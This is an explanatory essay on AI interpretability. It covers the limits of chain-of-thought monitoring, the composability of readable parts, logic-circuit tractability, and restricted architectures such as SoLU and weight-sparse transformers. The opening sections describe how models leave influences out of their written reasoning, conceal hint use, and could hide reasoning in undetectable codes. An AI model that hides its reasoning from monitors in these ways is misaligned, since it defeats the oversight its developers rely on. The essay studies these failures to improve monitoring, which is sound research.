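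A model that has to write out its reasoning to solve a problem may still leave out something important. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult medical cases and compared how often they chose the correct diagnosis with and without a particular fact about the patient. If a model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. In cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without writing first, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and another clinical fact at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

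This is consistent with the argument about depth. A depth limit forces a model to write out only long computations, and a very short computation can introduce a bias. A model may need many written steps to interpret a patient's laboratory results, but it can take the patient's sex into account within a single pass.

Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to be more reliable when the thing we want to detect takes many passes in a row. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* offers some evidence for this. It describes tests in which eleven models received hints about the answer to a question. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but when using a hint took real computation, they wrote that computation out. So a depth limit may protect better against a complicated secret plan than against a simple prejudice.

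Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer could also, in principle, hide reasoning in its text using a code that nobody can detect. One test is to paraphrase the text and see whether the model does worse, since rewording would probably destroy a code but keep the ordinary meaning.

### Better pretraining allows more unwritten reasoning

Opaque serial depth limits how much a model could do between tokens, but training affects how much it actually does. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning they predicted text better, did better at this. Some architectural changes helped too. Later stages of training could make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains.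 Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but conclude that monitoring written reasoning will get harder as models become more capable.

Better pretraining can change a model's weights without changing its architecture, so two models can have the same opaque serial depth while one does much more unwritten reasoning than the other. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and asks all the leading companies to publish how the two are related in their models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has also acknowledged that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without showing it in the text, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

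OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is for outsiders to separate the effects of training from those of architecture. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) compared the reasoning of several leading models and found that Astra's was the shortest, partly because it often does routine calculations without writing down each step. Sheffield and colleagues say that Astra is substantially harder to monitor than OpenAI's earlier models and that greater depth may be a significant reason, citing reports that it loops some of its layers. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI says the change came from greater capability and not from the architecture.

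OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. If OpenAI published the depths of Astra and the model just before it, calculated in the same way, outsiders could at least tell whether Astra's architecture allows more unread reasoning than its predecessor's.

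## Can readable parts be wired into a readable whole?

People can wire readable parts into a whole that is easy to query, but only if they also restrict the wiring. For logic gates, the most useful restrictions concern which inputs a gate's branches share and whether two branches can be true at once.

### Does interpretability compose?

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues that understanding a system's parts and how they connect isn't enough to understand the whole. He knows that a high voltage on one terminal of a transistor lets current flow between the other two. He also knows how to wire transistors into a processor, write a compiler for it, and program and train a neural network that runs on it. Yet someone who knows all this still doesn't know what is going on inside the trained network.

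Wentworth warns about plans that divide a system into tiny pieces and check each one, such as hiring ten thousand researchers to interpret one small circuit each. He could watch a single logic gate while a program runs and confirm that the gate does nothing suspicious, but watching every gate this way would do almost nothing to stop the program from behaving maliciously.

One commenter accepts that readable parts don't necessarily make a readable whole, but argues that people can choose arrangements that do. People run chip factories with billions of components and maintain the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code. The commenter thinks the difficulty is mostly engineering, and that the real danger is that an equally powerful system nobody understands might be much easier to build. Another commenter doubts that anyone understands such large systems well enough to give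 solid guarantees about them.

Wentworth's own example partly supports the reply. Engineers understand the processor and the compiler, which are also built from transistors, but not the trained weights, which nobody chose.

### A processor with no unknown parts

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried to understand the MOS 6502 chip from complete data about its parts. The chip was the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers had already photographed it under a microscope and mapped all 3,510 of its switching transistors and the connections between them. The map was accurate enough to simulate the voltage on every wire while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording then analysed the simulation with standard methods from neuroscience.

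In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 186 transistors were necessary for only one game. A neuroscientist might conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors, but these transistors belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders. The other methods had similar problems:

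| Method | Finding | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors respond strongly to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
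| Test whether one region's past activity predicts another's | In Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator on the registers | The accumulator does influence them |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns match the clock and the read–write signal | Correct, but it says little about how the chip processes information |

Electrical engineering students learn a much better description of the chip, a hierarchy that none of the methods recovered. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and uses the result to switch on parts such as the registers or the arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders contain logic gates, and the gates contain transistors.

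The study supports Wentworth, because full knowledge of the parts and connections was not enough to explain the chip. It also supports the reply, because people who know the chip's modules can read it. But it is mainly evidence against these particular methods. Jonas and Kording watched only the start of three games, and they expect that disabling transistors would have revealed more if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running. They also say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had any. Someone studying a trained network usually doesn't know which modules to look for.

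### Two rules for the branches of a gate

For logic circuits, there is an exact theory of which arrangements help. Darwiche and Marquis consider circuits of AND and OR gates in which only the inputs may be negated. Two of their conditions matter most:

- **Decomposability:** the branches of an AND gate never share an input variable.
- **Determinism:** the branches of an OR gate are never true at the same time.

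The three-unit network in the first section obeys both. It computes (x AND y) OR (NOT x AND z). Each AND reads two different variables, and the two ANDs can't both be true because one needs x to be 1 and the other needs it to be 0. We can therefore count the inputs that give a 1 in a single pass:

1. Suppose each input is 1 half the time. Then x, NOT x, y and z are each true with probability 1/2.
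2. At each AND, multiply the probabilities. Both ANDs get 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Multiplying is correct because the branches share no variables, so one branch gives no information about the other.
3. At the OR, add the probabilities to get 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Adding is correct because no input makes both branches true, so nothing counts twice.
4. There are 8 possible inputs, so the output is 1 on 4 of them.

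This method visits each connection once, so it also works for circuits with hundreds of inputs.

The guard example from the discussion of monotone gates, (x OR y) AND (y OR z), breaks both rules. Each OR is true with probability 3/4, and multiplying gives 9/16. The correct answer is 5/8, or 10/16, because a guard in the middle room makes both ORs true at once. The same function can be written as y OR (NOT y AND x AND z), which obeys both rules and gives 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. The first calculation failed because of how the gates were arranged, not because the function is hard to count.

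### Which questions each rule makes easy

Decomposability is useful on its own. To find out whether an AND can ever be true, we can check each branch separately, since no variable has to satisfy two branches at once. An OR can be true if any of its branches can. Determinism on its own doesn't make any of the questions that Darwiche and Marquis consider easy, but together with decomposability it allows counting. The table applies the rules to the questions from the first section:

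| Question | Decomposable | Decomposable and deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Can the output ever be 1? | Fast | Fast |
| On how many inputs is it 1? | #P-complete | Fast |
| Do these input values settle the output? | Fast if the output is 0, coNP-complete if it is 1 | Fast |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest change that flips the output? | Fast from 0 to 1, NP-complete from 1 to 0 | Fast |
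| Is this input irrelevant everywhere? | coNP-complete | Fast with a randomised test |

With both rules, we can find the smallest change that flips the output by counting the inputs that give a 1 at each distance from the current input, and stopping at the first distance where some input gives the other answer. Finding the smallest set of variables that settles the output stays hard. Bassan and colleagues note that this problem is NP-complete even for a single decision tree, and a tree that never tests the same variable twice on a path obeys both rules, because each leaf is an AND of tests on different variables and no input reaches two leaves.

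A vote among several trees loses this structure because the trees usually use the same inputs. This is partly why a vote among readable models is hard to explain, and why Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones.

The two rules also make a popular kind of explanation feasible to compute. SHAP scores divide the credit for one prediction among the inputs. An input's score is the average change in the expected output when that input is revealed, taken over every order in which the inputs could be revealed one at a time. With 20 inputs there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ orders. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives a fast algorithm for circuits that obey both rules, if the inputs vary independently. Dropping either rule makes the problem #P-hard.

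Monotone gates don't help here. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can even approximate the scores for a negation-free OR of two-input ANDs. For negation-free ORs of larger ANDs, no fast algorithm can reliably tell which of two inputs has the higher score.

An answer that can be computed quickly isn't always the one a reader wants, though. For the three-unit network on the input (1, 1, 0), with every input equally likely to be 0 or 1, the SHAP scores of x, y and z are 1/4, 3/8 and −1/8. The values of x and y already make the output 1, so z can't change it. But z still gets a negative score because learning that z is 0 before learning x makes an output of 1 less likely.

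Decomposability is a rule about wiring, and on its own it would restrict nothing if NOT gates could appear inside the circuit. Arenas and colleagues observe that De Morgan's laws would then let us replace every AND gate with OR and NOT gates, and a circuit with no AND gates is automatically decomposable.

### What the rules cost

Every Boolean function has a circuit that satisfies both rules. One example is the disjunctive normal form with one AND for each truth-table row where the function is true, which satisfies them because no input matches two rows. The size of the smallest circuit that satisfies both rules measures how restrictive they are.

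For some functions, this takes few gates. To compute the XOR of 100 inputs, we can read them one at a time and keep two signals, one for "an odd number of ones so far" and one for "an even number". If x is the next input, the new odd signal is (x AND old even) OR (NOT x AND old odd), and the new even signal is similar. Both rules hold at every step, and the whole circuit has about 600 gates.

For other functions, the decomposable circuit is very large. If two branches of an AND share variables, we can separate them by making a copy for each setting of the shared variables, as the guard example did with y. Twenty shared variables can require about a million copies. Cleverer rewriting often produces a smaller circuit, but under a standard assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, some circuits have no decomposable equivalent of moderate size. Darwiche and Marquis show, under the same kind of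 assumption, that also requiring determinism makes the circuits for some functions much larger still.

Composition also doesn't preserve decomposability the way it preserves monotonicity. Both x AND y and NOT x AND z are decomposable, but an AND of the two isn't, because both read x. Someone who joins two decomposable circuits may have to rebuild the result. *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) describes a stricter rule, which requires gates that multiply branches to divide the same set of variables in the same way wherever that set appears. Two circuits that divide their variables in the same way are easy to multiply together, although the rule can make each circuit larger.

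### Sums and products of probabilities

Probabilistic circuits use the same idea to represent how likely different combinations of values are. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) describes them as simplified neural networks with only three kinds of unit. Input units give the probabilities of single variables or small groups, sum units take weighted sums with no negative weights, and product units multiply.

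These limits on the units don't make the network easy to query. Peharz (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* that with arbitrary wiring, even summing the network's output over all possible inputs is intractable. But if the wiring makes every product decomposable and every sum smooth (all branches of a sum cover the same variables), we can compute the probability of any partial description exactly, in time proportional to the number of connections.

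Suppose a circuit describes whether it rains (x) and whether the bus is late (y), as a mixture of two kinds of day:

| Kind of day | Weight | Chance of rain | Chance of a late bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stormy | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Calm | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The probability of rain and a late bus is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.23. To find the probability of rain, we replace both chances of a late bus with 1 and run the circuit again, which gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. So if it rains, the bus is late with probability 0.23/0.41, or about 56%, compared with 31% overall. The circuit represents this dependence by adding two products, each of which treats rain and lateness as independent.

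The sum in this example isn't deterministic, since rain and a late bus can occur on either kind of day. Adding is still correct because the weights already divide the probability between the branches. Determinism is useful for other tasks, such as finding the most probable complete description, according to *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026).

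Probabilistic circuits can approximate any distribution, but some distributions that other models describe compactly need exponentially large circuits. Peharz considers this less damaging than it sounds, because in practice they have often performed competitively with less tractable models. But the guarantee is about calculating answers, and it can hold even if nobody knows what a sum unit deep inside a large circuit stands for.

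### Counting the cost of the wiring

Work on compositional interpretability tries to account for what a model's parts mean to people. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) represents a model as a diagram of boxes joined by wires. It distinguishes the diagram, the functions inside the boxes, and an interpretation that gives the boxes and wires a meaning in human terms. Every box in a decision tree has such a meaning, but a diagram of a neural network can show every unit without showing what any of them means.

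The wiring alone can support some explanations. If no path leads from an input to an output, that input can't influence the output, whatever the boxes compute. A bank could use this to show that a model's decision doesn't depend on an input such as a customer's age, though the model might still infer age from other inputs.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, turn the approach into a measure called compositional description length:

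description length = wiring + parts + interpretation

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the diagram, and the second is the number needed to describe the functions in its boxes. The third measures the effort of relating those functions to ideas the reader already has. Dividing a box into simpler boxes usually reduces the second term but increases the first.

In the circuit of 100 NAND gates that we measured earlier, restricting the units to NAND moves nearly all of the description into the wiring. The wiring takes 1,400 bits to describe. The parts add only 4 bits, enough for the truth table of one NAND gate, because a repeated part needs only one description. If we draw the same circuit as a single box, there is almost no wiring, but the box needs the full truth table of about a million bits.

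The NAND version is more than a million bits shorter, but that doesn't make it a better explanation. Gauderis and colleagues prove that dividing a model improves the total only if the first two terms fall by at least as much as the third rises. The third term depends on the reader, so nobody can calculate it from the weights alone. They suggest measuring the first two terms with a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people find easier to interpret. Compression then provably improves the explanation, but only if the code ranks structures correctly. Finding such a code is much of the original problem.

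Even a short total explanation would not guarantee fast answers, since the pseudorandom functions described earlier have compact circuits. Small errors in the explanations of individual parts can also compound. If each of ten layers can double the error it receives, and its explanation can add up to e more, the explanation of the whole can be off by as much as 1,023e.

### Why checking each unit isn't enough

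We can check that a network's weights are non-negative by looking at one unit at a time, but we can't check decomposability this way. An AND gate has the same truth table whether or not its branches share a variable, so we have to trace each branch back to the inputs. This is quick, but it requires knowing all the wiring below the gate.

Checking determinism can be much harder, because deciding whether two branches are ever true together can be as hard as satisfiability. Designers can avoid this search by using only ORs of the form (x AND something) OR (NOT x AND something else), as in the three-unit network. A reader can then see that the branches exclude each other, but has to look at both to do so.

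Limiting the number of connections doesn't enforce either rule. In the guard example with three rooms, every gate has two inputs and no weight is negative, but both branches of the AND still read y.

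## Do restricted components make trained networks easier to read?

Restricting a network's components has made single units and small circuits easier to read, but nobody has read a whole language model this way. Some restrictions barely reduce performance, but the one that has produced the clearest circuits requires at least 100 times as much compute to train and run a model. Since October 2026, researchers have argued that most units in ordinary language models are readable without any restriction.

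In these experiments, a unit is readable if its activity matches something a person can name, such as "text about music". This is different from computing a simple function. Every unit in a large NAND circuit computes a simple function, but its output may not match anything a person can name. A unit that depends on the input text in a very complicated way may still represent one familiar idea. The theorems in earlier sections are about functions, so they don't settle what these experiments would find.

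### Softmax linear units

An early attempt at Anthropic tried to give each concept its own unit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced a transformer's usual activation function with one that makes the units in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of the units' totals, and the function multiplies each total by its own softmax share. A single large value barely changes, so (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A signal spread over several units shrinks, so (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A network can therefore send a strong signal more effectively by putting it in one unit.

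To measure the effect, team members looked at passages of text that strongly activated a unit, without knowing which model the unit came from. They spent a minute or two on each unit and called it readable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of readable units rose from about 35% to about 60% with the restricted component. In a 64-layer model with 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%. They judged 60 units per model, so that last increase is from 20 units to 25, which could easily be due to chance.

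On its own, SoLU made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. A layer normalisation step straight after SoLU removed this penalty, but may also have removed part of the restriction. For example, SoLU turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 0, 0) into about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0), and layer normalisation then turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1). Layer normalisation can therefore return a weak signal to full strength after SoLU has shrunk it, whenever no stronger signal is present.

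One researcher checked for this by sorting about a thousand activations of a unit that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations were much more likely to have nothing to do with those words. The check was informal and the researcher knew which activations were which, but Elhage and colleagues thought the effect was too striking to dismiss. They suspected that SoLU had made some concepts readable and pushed others into small activations, where they were harder to find than before. Someone who looked only at the units' outputs before normalisation could mistakenly believe they understood everything.

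They later lost confidence in their measure as well, because it covers only strong activations. Once people design a network to make its strong activations readable, those activations are a poor guide to the weak ones.

SoLU produced more readable parts, at least among strong activations. In a model with only one layer, it also produced some readable rules for the model's behaviour. One unit responded to base64, a way of writing data as a jumble of letters and digits. Its output weights showed that it made similar jumbles more likely and English words less likely. In larger models, a unit's effect can't be read directly from its output weights, because later layers process its output. Elhage and colleagues added that even if all of a large model's millions of units were readable, people would still need a way to summarise them to understand the model as a whole.

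### Bilinear layers

Pearce and colleagues found the main patterns in small image classifiers from the eigenvectors of a single bilinear layer, without running the network on any data. Keeping only a handful of these patterns for each digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. When they retrained the classifiers from scratch, the most important patterns were much the same, with similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical.

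The weights also showed signs of overfitting in models trained without any safeguard against it. The main patterns in these models concentrated on a few outlying pixels. Adding random noise to the images during training made the patterns look more like digits.

The most convincing test used a task whose answer was known. In a public interpretability challenge, contestants had to work out the rule a classifier had learned, which was to output "true" when an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task and found that a single eigenvector v, which looked like the hidden picture, accounted for nearly all of the model's output. Its contribution is a multiple of (v·x)², which is large when the image x matches either v or its negative, so the whole rule is visible in the weights.

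The people who solved the original challenge needed the training data and a hint about what to look for. However, the method doesn't work on the challenge's original network. The test also suited a bilinear layer unusually well, because a rule that treats a picture and its negative alike is almost a square.

Language models with bilinear layers did as well as those with the best common alternative when trained for the same amount of time, and slightly worse when trained on the same amount of data.

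In a digit classifier with one bilinear layer, a few patterns per digit describe nearly everything the model does. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to making a whole model readable. The language-model results cover only parts of the model and small circuits. One circuit reverses the sentiment the model expects in the next word after "not". Researchers needed sparse autoencoders as well as the weights to find it, because people still have to work out what the layers pass to one another.

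### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Weight sparsity restricts the connections instead of the activation function. Gao and colleagues trained their sparse transformers on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its error below a fixed level. They removed a part by holding it at its average activity. They called what remained the circuit for that task, and their main measure of legibility was the average number of connections in these circuits.

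One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections:

1. In the first layer, one unit responds to either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention layer uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark.
3. It copies the other unit's signal to the end of the string, where the sign determines which mark the model writes.

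Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose ones that looked simple. The table gives the number of components in each explanation and the number of connections between those components and the rest of the network:

| Task | Components explained | Their connections |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the right quotation mark | 4 | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
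| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 | 100 |
| Close a flat or a nested list | 6 | 283, plus 1,217 for components left out of the explanation |

They thought it might be possible to find the quotation mark circuit without knowing the task in advance, but doubted this for the other two. A circuit can therefore be small and readable once someone has isolated it, even though its components have many other connections.

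The list circuit provides the best evidence that these explanations are right. It determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, then using softmax as a threshold on the average. In a simplified version, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should classify a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model, with nothing removed, made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Adding a comment with unmatched brackets before a flat list caused the opposite mistake.

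Gao and colleagues' circuits still fall short of a stricter test. If a part is irrelevant to a task, replacing its activity with any value it takes on other text should make no difference. They found this test much harder to pass than one that holds the part at its average. Some units also still serve several unrelated functions, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

### What sparsity costs and where the complexity goes

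Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that the fastest circuits on an AI chip multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which is inefficient when the nonzero weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits do about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

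For a network of a given size, making the weights sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Adding more possible connections while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. A larger network has more possible positions for each nonzero weight, so its pattern of connections holds more of what it has learned. When 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording the positions of the nonzero weights takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight.

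Training under this restriction therefore moved complexity into the wiring, which made the models easier to read. This makes sense because people can trace a few connections but not thousands of small weights. Gao and colleagues deliberately moved some of the complexity out of the sparse weights by giving each model an ordinary table of about 4 million entries that records which token tends to follow which.

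*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* also compares these models with an ordinary language model, Pythia-70m, in which far fewer single weights had an explanation. This is evidence that individual weights, the smallest parts of a sparse network, can be readable, but not yet that the whole network is, because one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

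### Are ordinary units already readable?

Units in ordinary networks may be easier to read than the case for these restrictions assumes. That case rests partly on the belief that the units are too mixed to read, and many researchers had given up on reading them directly. For example, Anthropic's Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, instead trained a sparse autoencoder to extract readable features from a one-layer transformer. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that descriptions using a language model's own units can be as sparse as those using such features, and they traced circuits through the units.

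In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire proposed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that networks rarely pack unrelated concepts into one unit. For example, a well-known unit in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects V-shapes, though researchers had long treated it as proof that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. Units can also come to respond to related ideas, as when a unit for the letters "iy" starts responding to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

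Units in language models can have positive or negative outputs, and Cammarata counts each sign separately as a "pole". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In the older GPT-2 XL, about 70% of 500 randomly chosen units had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's units. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi warns against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement.

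The share depends on what counts as one job. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look mixed.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what a unit adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, about the Gospels and about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. In both, it makes the word "John" more likely.

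In the sampled cases, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each unit has one meaning, since a unit could add one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another. A unit's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to relate units in different layers.

Nobody restricted the components of these language models to make them readable. Cammarata reports that almost none of the units in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary architectural improvements that researchers had developed to help deep networks learn. The model size and training data stayed the same. If this holds more widely, poor architecture caused some of the difficulty in interpreting networks that component constraints are meant to prevent.

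### From readable units to readable computations

A single prediction can depend on a very large number of readable units. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set all but the most active units in each layer of another Qwen model to zero. For each token, this model uses only selected parts of each layer, which together contain 4,096 units. Keeping 320 of these units raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. If 2–4% of those 320 were unexplained, as in Cammarata's audit, each layer would use about 6 to 13 unexplained units for every token.

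inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more units that the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models may have more specialised units, as Cammarata argues, and yet leave more of them for a reader to put together.

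Facts are similarly spread out. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those units represented concepts related to the fact. A reader could therefore identify the concepts a model used in an answer without yet knowing how it combined them.

Trained networks may also be hard to read partly because of the channel between their units. Each layer in a transformer reads from and adds to a shared list of values called the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to pack extra concepts into this list but not into the units, because packing them everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, restricting the units would leave most of the packing in place.

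### The practical case for restricting parts

The hardness theorems concern the worst network that obeys a rule, but training doesn't search for that network. A constraint can be useful if it changes the networks that training produces. Weight sparsity did this, making circuits about 16 times smaller. The explanation of the list circuit also predicted a mistake that was then found in the complete model and in ordinary models, which would be surprising if the explanation had left out something important about how the model handles lists.

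People can also use a restricted model to study an ordinary one without replacing it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with simple translators between their layers. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. They suggest training sparse models this way on narrow but important behaviours such as deception. This would cost far less than building a sparse version of an entire leading model.

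These successes are all limited to pieces that someone chose to look at. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that a unit for pointed objects might be harmless by itself but part of a dangerous plan when it is active together with a unit for socks. Checking units one at a time would not reveal this, just as knowing every transistor was not enough to explain the MOS 6502. Cammarata replies that explanations constrain one another, so each new one makes the rest easier to find, but calls it highly speculative that this might be most of what people need.

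Pressure to make parts readable can also move the unreadable computation to places that nobody measures. SoLU shows this risk, because its performance recovered when normalisation let weak, mixed signals through again. A developer who judged that model by its units' strongest activations would have seen only the improvement in readability.

These objections seem decisive against treating readable parts as evidence that a whole model is safe, but they are much weaker against using sparse models to study particular behaviours, where people can test an explanation by what it predicts. If most ordinary units are already readable, restricting connections looks more promising than restricting units, because the connections are still hard to follow. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because Gao and colleagues measured the 16-fold difference by pruning both kinds of model in the same way, and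 newer methods of tracing circuits through ordinary units might narrow it.
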